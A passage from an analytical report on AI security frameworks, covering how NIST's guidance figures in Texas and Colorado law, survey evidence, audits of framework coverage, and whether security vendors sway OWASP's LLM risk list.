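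The alliance also offers a questionnaire, based on the matrix, that customers can send to suppliers. Standard questions save both sides work and make suppliers easier to compare, but customers learn only what suppliers say about themselves unless somebody checks the answers.

### NIST's documents in state law

Two US states gave NIST's voluntary guidance some legal weight, and one has since withdrawn it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. Among other things, it forbids people to develop or deploy AI with the intention of encouraging suicide or crime, or of discriminating unlawfully. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* protects a defendant from liability if it discovered the violation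 through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

The profile matters for only one of the several ways to discover a violation, internal review. If a landlord's internal review revealed that an employee had deliberately set up a screening system to reject tenants of one religion, the landlord could use this defence if it had substantially complied with the profile. If it had learned this through red-team testing or a complaint from someone using the system, it could use the defence without following any framework.

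Only the attorney general can bring a case, and only after giving the company 60 days' notice and if the company has not corrected the violation in that time. This narrows the defence further, mainly to violations that a company cannot correct, which carry a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 each. A court would also have to decide what counts as substantial compliance with more than 200 suggested actions, most of which set no minimum. Because the law refers to the latest version of the profile, NIST can change the test for companies in Texas whenever it revises the document.

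None of this gives companies much reason to improve security. The act does not penalise a company for leaving its chatbot open to prompt injection, so it does not need a defence for companies that tried to prevent such attacks.

Colorado's 2024 AI act gave NIST's general framework a larger role. It required organisations that used AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care. They could show this with a risk management programme consistent with the framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). But the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before these duties took effect.

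Under the new law, a company can no longer use the old act's affirmative defence, a legal argument that can clear a defendant even if the accusation is true. Instead, it gets 60 days after a warning to correct the violation, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), mentions no risk management framework. It describes specific duties, such as telling people when an automated system affects a decision about them and letting them request a human review after an unfavourable result. These duties begin on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

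A Colorado company that adopted NIST's framework to prepare for the old act can still use it to organise its work, but doing so no longer seems to bring any special legal protection. The new duties are also easier to check, since a regulator can confirm that a company sent a notice much more easily than it can judge whether the company's whole risk programme is consistent with a general framework.

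### What companies have changed

Surveys show that many companies lack basic procedures for AI security, but they reveal little about any one framework's influence. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook* for 2025, 66 per cent of organisations expected AI to significantly affect cybersecurity over the next year, but only 37 per cent had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. HiddenLayer's 2025 threat report, which Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz cite, found that 61 per cent of organisations deploying AI had no dedicated security strategy for it. HiddenLayer sells AI security products and has sponsored OWASP's project, so it benefits when companies believe they are unprepared.

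Neither figure shows whether the better-prepared companies had followed OWASP, NIST or their own judgement. The British government's earlier survey of 350 businesses has the same limitation, and the three surveys used different questions, so they cannot show a trend. It would be more useful for researchers to ask the same companies each year which framework they used and what they had changed because of it. Researchers would also need to inspect some of the systems, because a company may say it uses OWASP's list without having applied it.

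A few companies have described how they use the documents. Fujitsu said in a press release from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) that it draws on OWASP's mappings and advice in developing its scanners for LLMs and AI agents, and that it uses OWASP's guidelines in its security evaluations. This is a real change in how a company works, but Fujitsu made the statement as a new sponsor and did not say whether its customers' systems had become harder to attack.

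The clearest improvements in security followed reports of specific flaws. Zapier added a confirmation step to its ChatGPT plugin, and Amazon and GitLab released fixes for prompt injection flaws with CVE numbers. In each case, outsiders could see the problem and the response. General guidance may have prevented many other flaws, but a developer who reads OWASP's list and decides not to give an assistant access to a mailbox leaves no public record. The lack of evidence is therefore not a good reason to think the guidance had no effect.

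A lack of agreed methods for checking security makes the effect even harder to measure. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*, a field-wide agenda, and concluded that organisations often deploy powerful models without established methods for assessing the security risks. When 14 workshop participants scored possible priorities, ways to audit AI companies and systems came seventh in importance.

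Regulators face the same difficulty as customers. Without an agreed test of whether an assistant resists hostile email, a regulator can check that a company has a policy and a test report, but not that the assistant is secure enough. Gekker and colleagues want standards with measurable requirements, such as how quickly a monitoring system must detect an attack and how many false alarms it may raise. They warn against vague instructions to "adequately protect" a model. ETSI's requirement to "identify appropriate measures" for access control is similarly vague.

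The experts also ranked setting AI security standards, agreeing on terms and specifying rigorous red-teaming among the ten most cost-effective priorities. The cost-effectiveness score accounted for work already under way, so the high rankings suggest that, three years after OWASP's first list, these experts still saw large gaps in the existing documents. They focused mainly on the most advanced models and on threats from hostile states, so a small company adding a chatbot to its website might rank its needs differently.

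Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security audits, and they disclose that several of the recommendations could increase demand for its services. Because of this, RAND, a research organisation whose staff also worked on the agenda, had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. The conflict of interest is a reason to be cautious about the agenda's high ranking of auditing, but NIST, which had nothing to sell, said much the same about the immature state of AI measurement in 2024.

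### Audits of what the frameworks leave out

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) is the fullest attempt to test the frameworks' coverage against real events. Huwyler, a professor of risk management, sorted 133 cases reported to the AI Incident Database between 30 May and 17 November 2025 into the nine categories of a new taxonomy. Misuse accounted for 81 cases, unreliable outputs for 36, supply chain problems for seven, and the other six categories together for only nine.

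Huwyler argues that existing frameworks leave out important risks. ATLAS largely excludes failures without an attacker, such as biased decisions or a model that becomes less accurate as the world changes. OWASP's list covers only LLM applications. Huwyler also criticises both for not connecting attacks to financial losses, which companies need to estimate when deciding how much to spend on protection or insurance.

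These descriptions are fair, but the incidents do not show how large the gaps are. Huwyler reports that all 133 cases fit the new taxonomy and that it covers more than ATLAS, OWASP's list and a threat report from the EU's cybersecurity agency, but not how many of the cases each of those would have covered. The perfect score is also less impressive than it sounds, because "misuse" includes everything from prompt injection to deepfakes and disinformation, so it will fit most cases in which somebody used AI to do harm. Huwyler also designed the taxonomy being tested, and reports no check by a second person.

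Some of the omissions are also deliberate. When a criminal uses a deepfake to impersonate someone's relative, there may be no flaw in an LLM application for a developer to fix, so the case doesn't belong on OWASP's list. That list does cover false answers from a chatbot, under Misinformation, but ATLAS doesn't. A better audit would start by defining which incidents each framework is meant to cover. Two people could then classify those incidents independently and report how many fit no category and how often they disagreed.

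People who criticise the frameworks often propose an alternative. Cisco and Huwyler each compared ATLAS and OWASP's list with a framework or taxonomy of their own. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz include a table that lists a limitation for each of seven existing frameworks and methods, including that NIST's is not prescriptive and that ATLAS has no steps for an assessment. The table has only a dash for their own work, though they discuss its limitations elsewhere. These criticisms may still be correct, but none of the comparisons is a neutral measure of coverage.

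### Security vendors and OWASP's list

OWASP's volunteers include many people whose employers sell protection against the risks they rank. In ReversingLabs' *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2.0*, Wilson called the first edition "very grass-roots" but said many of the companies interested in the second were new AI security startups. Since OWASP began offering sponsorships in November 2024, its GenAI Security Project has recruited new sponsors every few months. It announced nine in 2025 (*OWASP Gen AI Security Project Announces Nine New Sponsors*), eight in March 2026 and four that September, counting the security company F5 as new both times.

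Sponsoring the OWASP GenAI Security Project costs between $7,500 and $35,000 a year, depending on the sponsorship level and the size of the company, according to a price list from the project. In return, sponsors can have their logo in every document the project produces and take part in joint webinars (OWASP GenAI Security Project, *Become A Sponsor*). OWASP says sponsorship does not affect how it governs the project.

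Other parts of OWASP make this separation less clear. OWASP's *Partnership Opportunities* invites companies to "Shape Industry Standards" by contributing to projects such as the Top 10. The OWASP AI Exchange lists taking part in developing "global AI security guidelines, standards, and regulations" among the benefits of sponsorship. This benefit is more significant than displaying a sponsor's logo, because the AI Exchange has supplied text for international and European standards. Anyone may contribute to OWASP's projects without paying, so sponsors are not buying exclusive access. But OWASP weakens its claim to neutrality when it advertises influence and sponsorship together.

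Vendors also use the finished list to sell products. PromptArmor, one of the first sponsors, advertises reports that check a customer's suppliers against all ten categories of the OWASP list. OWASP publishes a directory of AI security products. By March 2026 larger companies had bought five former sponsors, including Lakera and Prompt Security, and OWASP presented this as a sign of its role "in shaping the AI security market". The purchases are poor evidence of that role, since the buyers may simply have wanted the technology, but OWASP clearly regards influence on the market as an achievement.

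The objection is that the list may reflect what security companies sell. A company that sells a filter for malicious prompts benefits if prompt injection ranks first, and its staff may sincerely believe it should because they work on it every day. The 2026 ranking fits this objection, since voters placed prompt injection far above its rank in the records and misinformation, which security products do less to solve, far below.

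Other explanations fit just as well. Security specialists tend to think about attackers whether or not they have anything to sell, and the records probably miss many prompt injections. Harang, who criticized much of the 2025 edition and had no part in writing it, called prompt injection "in many ways the fundamental vulnerability" of LLM applications. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes the problem just as seriously. The list's main advice is to limit what a model can do once an injection succeeds. Developers can follow much of that advice with ordinary code, so a seller of filters would not be expected to give it.

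The errors Harang found do not suggest that vendors controlled the text either, because they concern homomorphic encryption and federated learning, which are specialised techniques and not the filters and scanners that many of the sponsors sell. The missing advice on access to training data is more consistent with vendor control, since most companies already own access control tools and would not need a new product, but it could just as easily be an oversight.

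The best defence of OWASP's reliance on contributors with commercial interests is that few others had seen attacks on LLM applications in 2023. Excluding them would have lost much of the available knowledge. John Sotiropoulos, a member of the core group, worked for Kainos, which the British government later chose to write the guide to its code of practice. Governments evidently drew on the same small pool of experts. Anyone can also read OWASP's text and object to it, as Harang did.

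This is a good argument for letting vendors take part, but an open text is only a partial safeguard. Readers can spot a bad recommendation, but they can't easily tell why hundreds of voters ranked one risk above another. Outside critics also have less time than people whose employers pay them to contribute. OWASP could publish separate vote totals for security vendors' employees and everyone else. If the two groups ranked the risks similarly, the objection would be much weaker.

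OWASP could also copy the disclosure by Gekker and colleagues, which names the recommendations that would benefit particular companies. For each entry on the list, it could name the authors' employers and note which sell a product that addresses that risk. A security manager reading the entry on prompt injection would then know whether the people recommending a filter work for companies that sell one.
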